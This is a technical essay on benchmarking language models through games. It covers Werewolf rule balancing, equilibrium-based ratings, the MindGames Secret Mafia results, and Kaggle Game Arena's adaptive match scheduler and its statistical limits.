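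Kaggle's Game Arena runs Werewolf as well as poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report 31,472 games between eight models. Each game has eight players, who get their roles at random: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and the other six, who form the village, know only their own roles. A game alternates between two phases:

1. At night, the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose a victim.
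2. By day, the moderator reveals who died and what role they had. The survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and then vote to exile someone, whose role also becomes public.

The village wins by exiling both Werewolves. The Werewolves win when there are as many of them as surviving villagers. Everyone on a team wins or loses together, even players who died on the first night, so an eight-player game has only one yes-or-no result. A Villager who plays well can lose because five teammates voted badly.

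### Four rule changes

In pilot games under the usual rules, the village won too often because the Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. To measure the imbalance, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 500 games under each of four rule sets, with Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats so that neither side had the stronger player.

| Rule set | Village's win rate | Share of variance due to the role |
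|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 73.4% ± 3.9 | 17.4% |
| Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% ± 3.9 | 15.8% |
| Also, tied votes remove nobody, and players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% ± 4.3 | 3.4% |
| Also, the order rotates, and the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights in a row | 56.7% ± 4.3 | 1.4% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in a player's results comes from the role. For the standard rules, the calculation is:

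1. Six of the eight players belong to the village, so the average player wins 0.75 × 73.4% + 0.25 × 26.6% = 61.7% of the time.
2. Village players are 11.7 points above this average and Werewolves are 35.1 points below it. The variance due to the role is 0.75 × 0.117² + 0.25 × 0.351² = 0.041.
3. The total variance is 0.617 × 0.383 = 0.236.
4. The role's share is 0.041 / 0.236, or about 17%.

In Diplomacy, the power a player drew explained less than 1% of the variance in solos. After 100 games with random roles, luck in the role draw would typically move a model's win rate by 2.0 points under the standard rules and 0.6 points under the final rules. All sources of luck together would move it by about 5 points under either set of rules.

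The final share of 1.4% is uncertain. The interval for the village's win rate runs from 52.4% to 61.0%, which corresponds to shares from 0.2% to 3.7%.

The experiment also doesn't show which change mattered most. The village's win rate fell the most, by 11.8 points, when the tie rule and the speaking order changed together. Peaceful ties plausibly help the Werewolves, because a day without an exile brings them another night. The ban on repeated protection, which directly targets the Seer's strategy, was part of the last step, which lowered the village's win rate by only 3.9 points, or 1.3 standard errors.

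### Balanced for which players?

The 56.7% figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro playing against itself. A model that lies well but reasons badly would win more often as a Werewolf under the same rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the win rates depend on the model, but expect the comparison between rule sets to hold.

*RuleSmith* (2026) tests how far such a balance carries over to other players. It uses a small war game with two unequal factions, the Empire and the Nomads, and adjusts 12 numbers in the rules, such as the damage per attack and the cost of a new unit. Two language models play 16 to 64 games under each candidate set of rules, and an optimiser uses the results to choose the next candidate. After 100 candidates, the one that looks best is tested separately.

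The players were a small and a large version of the open-weight model InternVL3.5, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the Empire's win rate over 100 new games for each combination:

| Rules tuned with | Both small | Small Empire, large Nomads | Large Empire, small Nomads | Both large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 48% | 32% | 73% | 55% |
| Small Empire, large Nomads | 81% | 47% | 91% | 75% |
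| Large Empire, small Nomads | 37% | 6% | 52% | 29% |
| Both large | 53% | 24% | 81% | 51% |

In the bottom row, the Empire's win rate falls from 51% to 24% when the small model takes it over. Most of this drop comes from the difference in skill between the models. When the small model plays the Nomads instead, the Empire wins 81% of games. The Empire's average over the two assignments is 52.5%, so the factions remain nearly even, and the large model wins about four games in five with either of them.

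In the second row, the optimiser made the game even between a weak Empire player and a strong Nomads player by giving the Empire better rules. When two equal models play under those rules, the Empire wins 75% or 81% of games. An organiser who adjusts the rules until two unequal models finish level would erase the difference that the tournament is supposed to measure.

Rules tuned with equal players transferred better to other players. The Empire won 50% of games when Qwen models played under rules tuned with InternVL, a different model family. It won 53.3% of 60 games between people, but the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and the study had only three human participants.

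Rules that look balanced during tuning also need to be tested on new games. In one run of *RuleSmith*, the chosen rules looked perfectly balanced during the search, but the Empire won 57.7% of 300 new games, with an interval from 52.0% to 63.1%. An optimiser that picks the best of 100 noisy results tends to pick one that was partly lucky.

### A game between raters

Even with balanced rules, a single win rate would not show which roles a model plays well. Half the seats are Villagers, so the average would also weight that role four times as heavily as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead use game-theoretic evaluation, a method that Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

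Liu and colleagues designed the new ratings for sites where users submit prompts and compare the models' answers. If many users submit similar prompts, ordinary Elo ratings favour whichever models answer those prompts well. In a test with 17 models, the researchers added copies of prompts that the top model answered badly. With 250 copies, its Elo rank dropped considerably, but it stayed first in the new ratings even with 500.

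For Werewolf, roles replace prompts. The method works like this:

1. Calculate each model's win rate in each role.
2. Imagine a game in which two raters each choose a model and an examiner chooses a role.
3. Each rater scores the win rate of their own model in that role minus the win rate of the other rater's model.
4. The examiner scores the size of the gap, so roles that separate the two models are worth more.
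5. Find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for all combinations of choices. If a referee drew a combination and privately told each player their part, nobody would gain by disobeying. Many such equilibria can exist, and the method takes the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
6. A model's rating is what a rater would gain or lose by always choosing that model while the others follow the referee.

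Suppose there are only two models and two roles, and a quarter of the players are Werewolves:

| Model | Win rate as Werewolf | Win rate as Villager | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 55% |

A is 10 points better as Werewolf, and B is 6 points better as Villager. The most evenly spread equilibrium is:

| Examiner's role | Both raters choose A | Both choose B | One chooses each |
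|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 18.5% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Villager | 18.5% | 32.0% | 0% |

Now suppose the first rater always chooses A. In 7.5% + 23.5% / 2 = 19.2% of cases, the second rater has B and the role is Werewolf. The first rater gains 10 points each time, which contributes +1.9. In 32.0% of cases, the second rater has B and the role is Villager. The first rater loses 6 points each time, which contributes −1.9. In all other cases, both raters have A and the score is zero. A's rating is therefore 0.

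If the first rater always chooses B, the second rater has A with Werewolf in 30.3% of cases and with Villager in 18.5%. The contributions of −3.0 and +1.1 give B a rating of −1.9.

| Model | Werewolf contribution | Villager contribution | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| B | −3.0 | +1.1 | −1.9 |

A ranks first even though B wins more games overall when roles are assigned randomly. The examiner favors the role with the larger gap, so A's advantage as Werewolf counts for more than it would in a normal mix of seats.

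The example uses plain win rates, but Game Arena adjusts them before computing ratings. It treats each win rate as the centre of a bell curve and replaces the gap between two models with the probability that a random draw from one curve exceeds one from the other. According to the paper's formula, each curve has the standard deviation of a single game's result, about 0.5. For win rates of 60% and 50%, this probability is about 56%. The final ratings are therefore closer together than the win rates.

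Adding several versions of one model may also affect Game Arena's ratings, a problem the method was meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that choosing the most evenly spread equilibrium by the usual measure, Shannon entropy, does not prevent this, so they developed a measure that recognises duplicates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only a "maximum entropy" equilibrium for Game Arena.

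### First place is close to the ceiling

The table compares the equilibrium ratings with Elo ratings from the same games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated the Elo ratings by counting how often one model won while another lost. GPT-5 mini's Elo rating is fixed at zero.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 | 151 | 144 to 160 |
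| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 | 124 | 116 to 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 | 96 | 89 to 105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 | 0 | fixed |

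The maximum rating is zero, according to the documentation of *polarix*, the Google DeepMind software used to compute the ratings. This follows from the definition, because no player can gain by departing from an equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 0.10% is slightly above zero, probably because the software only approximates the equilibrium.

A rating near zero doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. If a model were better than all the others in every role, both raters would always choose it, and its rating would be zero whether it led by 1 point or by 20. The size of the lead would appear only in the other models' lower ratings. A model can also get the top rating without being the best at anything. In an example in the *polarix* documentation, the winner is a generalist that comes second in two of three tasks and ties for second in the third.

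The role contributions are the most useful part of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lose points as the Seer, perhaps because they share what they know in ways that make others suspicious. GPT-5 mini does badly in every role. Gemini 3 Flash's contributions add up to −0.36%, so at least one must be negative, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe both Gemini models as having positive contributions across the roles.

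The published intervals cover only the totals. If all models appeared equally often, each played about 3,900 games as the Seer and 15,700 as a Villager. The standard error of a model's win rate would then be about 0.8 points as the Seer and 0.4 points as a Villager. The method also does not correct for teammates, so a model that happened to have strong partners when it was the Seer would look like a strong Seer.

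The researchers tried to measure teamwork directly by ranking the 28 possible pairs of models, but the results were too close to separate the pairs. Two players out of eight have a limited effect on a result that the whole team shares, which is a more likely reason than missing data, which the researchers suggest may be responsible. They note that 48% of the comparisons between pairs were empty, but 336 of the 756 entries had to be empty because two pairs that share a model cannot be on opposite sides. Only 32 of the remaining 420 were empty.

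### Do narrower intervals mean better ratings?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also rated the models with a group version of Elo and with OpenSkill, an open-source relative of TrueSkill. The rankings were similar to those from game-theoretic evaluation, but the intervals were wider and the top models were harder to separate. The researchers consider this difference an advantage of game-theoretic evaluation.

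A rating's interval has to be compared with the gaps between models, because a method that rated every model zero would have no uncertainty and would be useless. The Elo ratings in the table do well on this measure. The gap between first and last place is about 19 times its margin of error on the Elo scale, compared with about 6 times on the equilibrium scale. The researchers calculated the group Elo in their comparison differently, so its wide intervals may be due to their method.

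Gemini 3 Pro is clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on both scales, by 0.46 ± 0.33 on the equilibrium scale and 27 ± 11 in Elo. Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 0.76 ± 0.68 on the equilibrium scale, but by only 2 ± 11 in Elo. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced that the company's two Gemini models held the top two places. Both methods give that order, but the Elo difference is too small to show whether Flash or GPT-5.2 is really second.

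Correcting for the luck of the role draw can't explain the narrower intervals either. If roles account for 1.4% of the variance, the correction narrows an interval by about 0.7%. Even under the standard rules, where roles account for 17%, it would narrow the interval by only 9%.

The ceiling at zero more likely explains the narrow intervals at the top. The margins grow steadily from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.15 for GPT-5 mini, whereas the Elo margins are all about 8. A leader's rating can hardly vary, because it stays near zero in every bootstrap sample in which that model leads. The bootstrap is also unreliable for values at the edge of their possible range, and Gemini 3 Pro's interval lies mostly above the maximum of zero.

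A better test would be to split the games at random into two halves, rate the models on each half and check how well the two rankings agree. Simulated games between models of known strength could also show whether the 95% intervals contain the true ratings 95% of the time.

The number of games matters more here than the choice of method. The head-to-head results from all 31,472 games contain no cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of two cycles per sample when they resampled only 1,000 games at a time. A researcher running a tournament of that size could easily mistake noise for some models' special weaknesses against others.

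### Mafia and Codenames at NeurIPS 2025

The MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025 was much less controlled. According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. One was Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf with two Mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective and two Villagers. Another was Codenames, in which two teams of two compete to find their words on a shared board. In each team, a Spymaster gives one-word clues and an Operative guesses.

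The software shuffled the roles at random for each game of Secret Mafia. *MINDGAMES* compares each agent's win rate in a role with its average over all roles. Agents generally did better than their own average as Mafia and worse in the other three roles. In Codenames, the roles were nearly even. This is unsurprising because the two sides have the same tasks and a Spymaster always wins or loses with their Operative, so the only possible role effect is an advantage of one team over the other, for example from moving first.

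The size of the Mafia advantage depends on the agent. One team reported that a redesign raised its agent's win rate as a Villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as Mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The redesign more than halved the gap between its win rates in the two roles without any change to the rules.

Missing records and invalid actions complicate the estimate. The dataset leaves out players who died before their first action, about 11% of the players in the final stage. If these were mostly villagers in games that the Mafia won, the true role effect is larger than the estimate. Half of the games in that stage contained at least one invalid action. The software silently corrected invalid actions by the Doctor and the Detective, which may have wasted some of the village's abilities. Part of the Mafia advantage may therefore come from villagers' mistakes with the rules.

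These mistakes also affected the rankings. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. *MINDGAMES* concludes that high ratings in Secret Mafia mainly reflect surviving other agents' failures.

The TrueSkill ratings were also imprecise. The top two agents in that division were rated 27.2 ± 2.8 after 130 games and 23.8 ± 2.8 after 132. The margins seem to be single standard deviations, because agents with only one game have margins of about 6 or 7, slightly below TrueSkill's starting value of 8.3. If so, the difference of 3.4 between the top two has a standard error of 4.0, and either agent could be the better one. The leader is clearly better than the fourth agent, rated 12.5. In Colonel Blotto, a two-player game in the same competition, 98 games reduced one agent's margin to 1.1. A Secret Mafia result gives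 less information about each player because it depends on six players.

Agents in the open division needed only 50 games to qualify, and their ratings sometimes disagreed with their win rates. One won 77.4% of 53 games and was rated −0.1, while another won 66.0% of 50 games and was rated 4.7. Chance in role assignment probably explains only a small part of this. If Mafia members win 70% of the time and everyone else 30%, each extra Mafia game adds 0.4 wins on average. Over 50 games, an agent would be Mafia 16.7 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. One standard deviation therefore changes its expected win rate by 2.7 points, far less than the 11-point difference between these two agents. Opponent strength is a more likely cause, because the pool also contained the organisers' baseline agents.

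Organisers can remove the luck of the role draw without computing an equilibrium, by averaging an agent's win rates over the roles. Gray and colleagues averaged over the powers in the same way, but here each role is weighted by its share of the seats. Suppose an agent wins 15 of 20 games as Mafia and 9 of 30 in the other roles. Its raw win rate is 24 / 50 = 48%. Mafia members have a third of the seats, so the corrected rate is ⅓ × 75% + ⅔ × 30% = 45%. *MINDGAMES* recommends publishing the results for each role next to the total, which would let readers do this calculation themselves.

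## Deciding how many games to play

Most of the tournaments described so far gave every pair of models the same number of games. In the first Game Arena chess contest, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair play 40 games, 20 with each colour. This is simple, but it spends money on pairs whose order is already obvious and can leave close pairs undecided. An adaptive schedule uses the results so far to choose which models play next.

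Kaggle's Game Arena now works this way, as *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The study covers 39 models and ten games. Eight are two-player games, including chess, poker and Bargaining, in which players divide items without knowing how much the other player values them. Word Association (a relative of Codenames) and the Coin Game have two teams of two, with the same model in both seats of a team. An episode is a single game, or 100 hands in poker. By November 2026, the models had played 147,015 episodes at a cost of $1.438 million.

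### From results to a shorter schedule

The scheduler treats each game separately. It also counts A against B separately from B against A, because the order determines who gets which seat. Each order starts with a target of 20 episodes in most games, 40 in Bargaining and Four in a Row, and 100 in poker. About every four minutes, the software repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the finished episodes, with a mild penalty on extreme strengths.
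2. For each pair, divide the gap between the two strengths by its standard error. The confidence in the pair's order is the area under the bell curve to the left of this number, so it is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as the evidence grows.
3. Keep the full target if the confidence is 0.95 or less. Above that, calculate x = (confidence − 0.95) / 0.05, multiply the target by 1 − x³ and round down.
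4. Subtract the episodes that have finished or are under way, and request the rest.
5. If a pair has played a seed in only one seat order, request the missing mirrored game, even if the pair has reached its reduced target.

Suppose A has beaten B in 15 of 20 episodes and neither has met anyone else. The fit puts A 169 Elo points ahead (it would be 191 without the penalty), with a standard error of 82. The gap is 2.06 standard errors, which gives a confidence of about 0.98. In Plomecka and colleagues' own example, a confidence of 0.98 meets a target of 100:

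**x = (0.98 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.6**

**new target = 100 × (1 − 0.6³) = 100 × 0.784 = 78**

If the pair has already played 60 episodes in that seat order, the scheduler requests 18 more. If it has played 78 or more, the scheduler requests none. The target falls slowly at first and then steeply:

| Confidence | Gap in standard errors | Target, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 100 |
| 0.96 | 1.75 | 99 |
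| 0.97 | 1.88 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 2.05 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 48 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 5 |

Two models can be ranked with high confidence even if they play hardly any games against each other. If A regularly beats C and C regularly beats B, the fitted ratings imply that A is better than B. Larger pools contain more of these indirect comparisons, and in simulations the share of episodes saved rose from 61.6% with 10 models to 76.3% with 50.

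### What the scheduler saved

Playing every pair up to its full target would have taken 384,200 episodes and $3.807 million. The scheduler saved 61.7% of the episodes and 62.2% of the money. The saving ranged from 50.5% in Bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their full target, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

These percentages depend on the full target. If Kaggle had set it twice as high, obvious pairs would still have stopped early and the reported reduction in games would have been larger, even though no fewer games would have been played. A better test would compare the quality of the scheduler's ranking with that of a uniform schedule using the same number of games.

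Plomecka and colleagues ran that test on an earlier chess tournament in which each of the 153 pairs of 18 models had played 40 games, for a total of 6,120. They fed the recorded games to the scheduler in 200 different random orders. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average.

| Agreement with the full tournament | Scheduler | Uniform schedule, same number of games |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order, out of 153 | 151.3 | 149.8 |
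| Same order for the six pairs within 40 points | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same five models at the top | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical difference in ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The scheduler improved the ranking but not the ratings. A uniform schedule needed about 60% of the tournament's games, 2.5 times as many as the scheduler, to rank the models equally well. The scheduler reversed the top two models in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.0% for the uniform schedule. But these two were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with an interval from −62 to 67, so their correct order is uncertain.

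This comparison favours the scheduler somewhat. It plays close pairs to the limit, so for those pairs it uses exactly the games that produced the reference ranking. Simulations avoid the problem because the true strengths are known. With 30 simulated models, and therefore 435 pairs, the published rank correlations imply the following errors:

| Schedule | Episodes | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
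| Every pair plays 40 | 17,400 | 8.0 |
| Scheduler | 4,969 | 11.5 |
| Uniform, same budget | about 4,970 | 14.6 |

Cutting 71% of the episodes added between three and four errors, about half as many as an equally short uniform schedule would have.

Another simulation gave the first seat an advantage of 60 Elo points, enough to win 58.5% of decisive games between equal players, and made draws common. The scheduler still saved 69.6% and put about 11 pairs in the wrong order. The seat effect did little harm because the models swapped seats. The fit has no seat term, so an unmatched game from the better seat would inflate that player's rating. The scheduler therefore requests any missing mirrored games.

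Real seat effects can be larger than the one in the simulation. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, an advantage of about 82 Elo points. The simulation also gave every model the same benefit from the first seat, so it did not test whether some models benefit more than others.

### One episode counted as four

In the two team games, the scheduler mistakenly compared each seat on one team with each seat on the other, so each result entered the fit 2 × 2 = 4 times. The four identical records counted as independent episodes, which made the standard error about half as large as it should have been.

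A pair whose gap is 1.5 standard errors has a confidence of 0.933, so it should keep its full target of 20 episodes per seat order. Counting every result four times makes the gap appear to be 3 standard errors, which raises the confidence to 0.9987 and lowers the target to 1.

Plomecka and colleagues simulated both ways of counting. The error rates below are for pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95:

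| | Wrong order, four records | Wrong order, one record | Saving, four records | Saving, one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | 1.68% | 0.26% | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| Coin Game | 0.43% | 0.03% | 75.6% | 62.8% |

Even 1.68% is well below the 5% that a confidence of 0.95 might suggest, because most of the confident pairs are far apart. In the real data, counting each episode once would move 38 of 624 pairs in Word Association and 55 of 708 in the Coin Game below the 0.95 threshold.

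The error hardly affects the money saved, since team games are cheap. The eight two-player games saved 61.9% of their episodes. If the team games had saved nothing, the whole suite would still have saved 53.3% of episodes and 61.0% of the cost. The published leaderboard counts each episode once, so the error changed which episodes the models played but not how much each one counted.

### Looking at the results every four minutes

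A 5% false-positive rate applies only to a single look at the results, because each additional look is another chance for a false positive. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated 200 checks of a leaderboard of six equally good models. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs.

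Kaggle's threshold is looser than it sounds. For two equal models, a single look would show a confidence above 0.95 about 10% of the time, since either model could be the lucky one. However, the gradual cut in the target requires more evidence to stop a pair early than to stop it late. With a target of 20, the requirements are:

| Episodes played in each seat order | Gap needed to stop, in standard errors |
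|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 2.0 |

In the main simulations, only 0.13% of confident pairs were in the wrong order. This low rate is reassuring for a pool with widely spread strengths, but a pool with many near-ties would produce more mistakes. If a pair stops playing after a lucky run, it gets no new direct games to correct the error unless results against other opponents lower the confidence again. Plomecka and colleagues use the confidence only for scheduling and publish separate bootstrap intervals, but those intervals still treat the number of episodes as fixed in advance.

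Some methods remain valid however often the organiser checks the results. Khosravi and Huo explain them with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A before every episode. If A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The organiser can therefore check after every episode and declare A better as soon as the gambler has 20 units.

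Suppose A really wins 75% of the time, there are no draws and the gambler stakes half the money each time at even odds. The expected growth in the logarithm of the money is

**0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131 per episode**

Reaching 20 units takes about ln 20 / 0.131 = 23 episodes. A guarantee for the whole leaderboard is more expensive. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces such a method for pairwise contests. As Khosravi and Huo describe it, the method divides the 5% equally among all ordered pairs. With 39 models, the gambler would need 39 × 38 / 0.05 = 29,640 units, which takes about 79 episodes. That is twice Kaggle's usual maximum of 40 for a pair, even though a 75% win rate is a large gap. (This calculation uses only direct games between the two models, while Kaggle's fit also learns from other opponents.)

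Testing fewer pairs would reduce the number of games needed for the guarantee. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) runs similar tests inside a sorting algorithm and divides the permitted error among the comparisons it makes. A good sorting algorithm needs roughly 154 comparisons to order 39 items, instead of testing all 741 pairs. But sorting assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, which isn't always true in games.

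### Narrow intervals, undecided ranks

Kaggle fits one Bradley–Terry model to all ten games for its combined leaderboard. It weights each episode by 1 divided by the number of episodes in its game, so every game has the same total weight and those with the most episodes don't dominate the ranking. Poker had 29,932 episodes and chess had 8,838, so one chess episode counts as much as 3.4 poker episodes.

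For the published intervals, Plomecka and colleagues redrew episodes 500 times within each game and seat order. They then repeated the calculation with other units of replication:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Average width of a 95% interval | Pairs separated, out of 741 |
|---|---|---|
| Single records, with four per team episode | 12.65 points | 695 |
| Single episodes | 13.82 points | 691 |
| Mirrored episodes together | 13.82 points | 693 |

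The method in the first row repeats the scheduler's error and makes the intervals too narrow. It is better to redraw mirrored episodes together, because they share a seed. Doing so narrowed the intervals by 10% in poker and 12% in Bargaining but hardly changed the average over all games. The two extra separated pairs may be due to chance in the bootstrap.

Mirroring makes the poker interval 10% narrower, which corresponds to 19% less variance. This implies that when two models play the same cards, their results have a correlation of only about 0.19. That correlation is for winning or losing a 100-hand episode, and it may be different for chips.

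An average width of 13.8 points is small on a scale that runs from 78 (GPT-6 Luna) to 424 (Gemini 4 Carbon), but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard are separated. Of all 741 pairs, which include easy comparisons such as first against last, 48 are unresolved, and 27 of those are neighbours.

The middle of the table is especially crowded. Eleven models, from GPT-6.1 Terra in 14th place to GPT-5.2 in 24th, lie within 34 points, so neighbours are 3.4 points apart on average. The margin of error for the difference between two models is typically about ±10. Even GPT-5.4's interval, one of the narrowest at 201.4 to 213.8, contains the ratings of GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Sol.

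The scheduler already concentrates on these models. Even matches are the most informative about a gap, and models in the middle have many close opponents, so they tend to play the most episodes and have narrow intervals. Reducing the margin to the typical gap of 3.4 points would still take about eight times as many episodes. The count of 693 separated pairs is also not corrected for testing 741 pairs.

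### Targets without a power calculation

Plomecka and colleagues describe the targets of 20, 40 and 100 as "operational settings", not statistically derived sample sizes. By the fixed-sample formula, the usual 40 episodes per pair, taken on their own, give a win rate near 50% a standard error of √(0.25 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. To be detected with 80% power, a difference must be 2.8 standard errors, or 22 points. The better model would therefore have to win 72% of the time, a gap of 165 Elo points. A gap of 40 Elo points would take about 600 episodes to detect.

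The real comparisons are more precise than this because they also use results against other opponents. But nobody chose the number 40 to reach a particular precision, and two practically equal models will play all their episodes without the results showing which is better.

*Fishtest Mathematics* documents a different approach, which developers of the chess program Stockfish use to test changes. Before a test starts, they choose two hypotheses, for example that a new version is no stronger or that it is stronger by a specified amount. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the test continues until the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This threshold already allows for checking the results repeatedly during the test. The test can also end with the conclusion that the improvement is too small to matter, whereas Kaggle's rule stops early only when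 one model is clearly better.

Stockfish's developers also analyse games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. Kaggle could do the same with its mirrored games. Organisers would then choose the smallest gap in strength worth detecting, and stop matching two models once it is clear which is stronger or once a gap of that size has become implausible.

A power calculation could also show how to divide the budget better between games. Poker cost about $35 an episode and took 72.5% of the budget, while Dark Hex cost 78 cents an episode. If both games are equally noisy and count equally towards the rating, a given precision costs least when the number of episodes is inversely proportional to the square root of the price per episode. Dark Hex would then have 6.7 times as many episodes as poker, but poker had 2.4 times as many as Dark Hex. The scheduler works on each game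 separately, so it can't shift money between them.

### One strength for ten games

The combined leaderboard uses one number to describe a model in every game. Gemini 4 Carbon is first overall but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 247 and 243 points. Against Sol, Opus won 54 games, drew 1 and lost 13 across four board games, but it lost all eight chess games and 118 of 200 poker episodes. The combined rating is a reasonable average over these ten games, but it poorly predicts how a model will do in any one of them.

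When a single strength number per player can't describe the results, the schedule can change the ratings. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and C 60% of the time, although B and C have the same rating. If A plays both equally often, it wins 75% of its games and its fitted rating is 191 points above theirs. An adaptive scheduler soon stops assigning the lopsided games against B. If nine out of ten of A's games are against C, its win rate falls to 63% and its lead to 92 points. More games on the same schedule would only make the 92-point estimate more precise.

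Plomecka and colleagues found this effect when they removed each model and simulated its return. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The simulated scheduler nearly always stopped very lopsided matches after two episodes, while the real system had played 6.9 on average.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun et al., 2026) describes the same problem in leaderboards based on human votes. It corrects for this by dividing each result's weight by the probability that the schedule would choose that pair. In the example, each game against B would get nine times the weight of a game against C, which restores the 75% average. This works only if the schedule picks pairs at random and every pair has a known probability above zero.

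Kaggle's rule specifies targets rather than probabilities. A simple substitute is to give each pair the same total weight. When Plomecka and colleagues tried this, 22 of the 741 pairs changed order and no model moved more than four places.

### Choosing the task as well as the players

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) define the problem more broadly in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The algorithm's error is the distance between its ranking and the true one, averaged over all rounds. Algorithms that find a good ranking early therefore do better, which suits a leaderboard that people read while it is still changing.

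They tested eight agents on artificial tasks and on simulated scores from 57 Atari video games. The table converts some of the average errors into wrongly ordered pairs, out of 28, over 10,000 rounds:

| Method | Artificial tasks, mostly in agreement | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.06 | 7.3 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Averaging scores worked best on the artificial tasks but very badly on Atari, where the same number of points can mean different things in different games. This supports Kaggle's decision to reduce every episode to a win, draw or loss before combining games. However, Soft Condorcet Optimization had an advantage on Atari. No true ranking existed there, so results were compared with the ranking that disagreed least with those from the individual games, and this method is also designed to minimise disagreement.

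Most of the algorithms in the comparison chose tasks and agents at random, so the experiment tests ways of calculating a ranking more than ways of choosing games. An algorithm that selected a representative subset of tasks did best when the agents' rankings differed greatly between the artificial tasks. But an algorithm that favoured agents with high or uncertain scores still put about two pairs of agents in the wrong order on Atari. Kaggle's chess replay is more direct evidence that choosing opponents adaptively can help.

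### Adapting the scheduler to seven players

All ten games in Kaggle's suite have two sides, and the suite does not include Werewolf. A scheduler for Diplomacy would have to choose seven models and assign each one a power, instead of choosing two models and their seat order.

The scheduler would first need to account for the fact that the 21 pairwise results of a seven-player game are not independent. If it treated them as independent, a gap of 1.2 standard errors between two equal players would appear to be almost 2, and its confidence that the leading player is better would rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Resampling whole games instead of individual pairwise results would prevent this.

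An incomplete rotation is the equivalent of a missing mirrored game. If seven models have played four games, each with a different power every time, the scheduler should request the remaining three games before it drops that line-up, even if the ranking already seems clear. The smallest balanced step is therefore seven games instead of two. A seat term in the fit could correct for unfinished rotations.

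Savings would probably also be smaller, because a Diplomacy game includes all 21 pairs of its seven models, while a chess scheduler can skip a decided pair and play an undecided one. If only neighbours in the ranking remain undecided, at most six of the 21 pairs are useful, even when the seven models are ranked consecutively.

With 39 models, there are about 15.4 million possible line-ups, too many to evaluate every few minutes. A program could draw a few thousand at random and pick the one with the most undecided pairs, but this would keep seating models of similar strength together. A Bradley–Terry fit can adjust for stronger opponents but not for the different alliances they may form. Some tables should have completely random line-ups, so that every model also plays against the whole field.

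## Rankings that do not repeat

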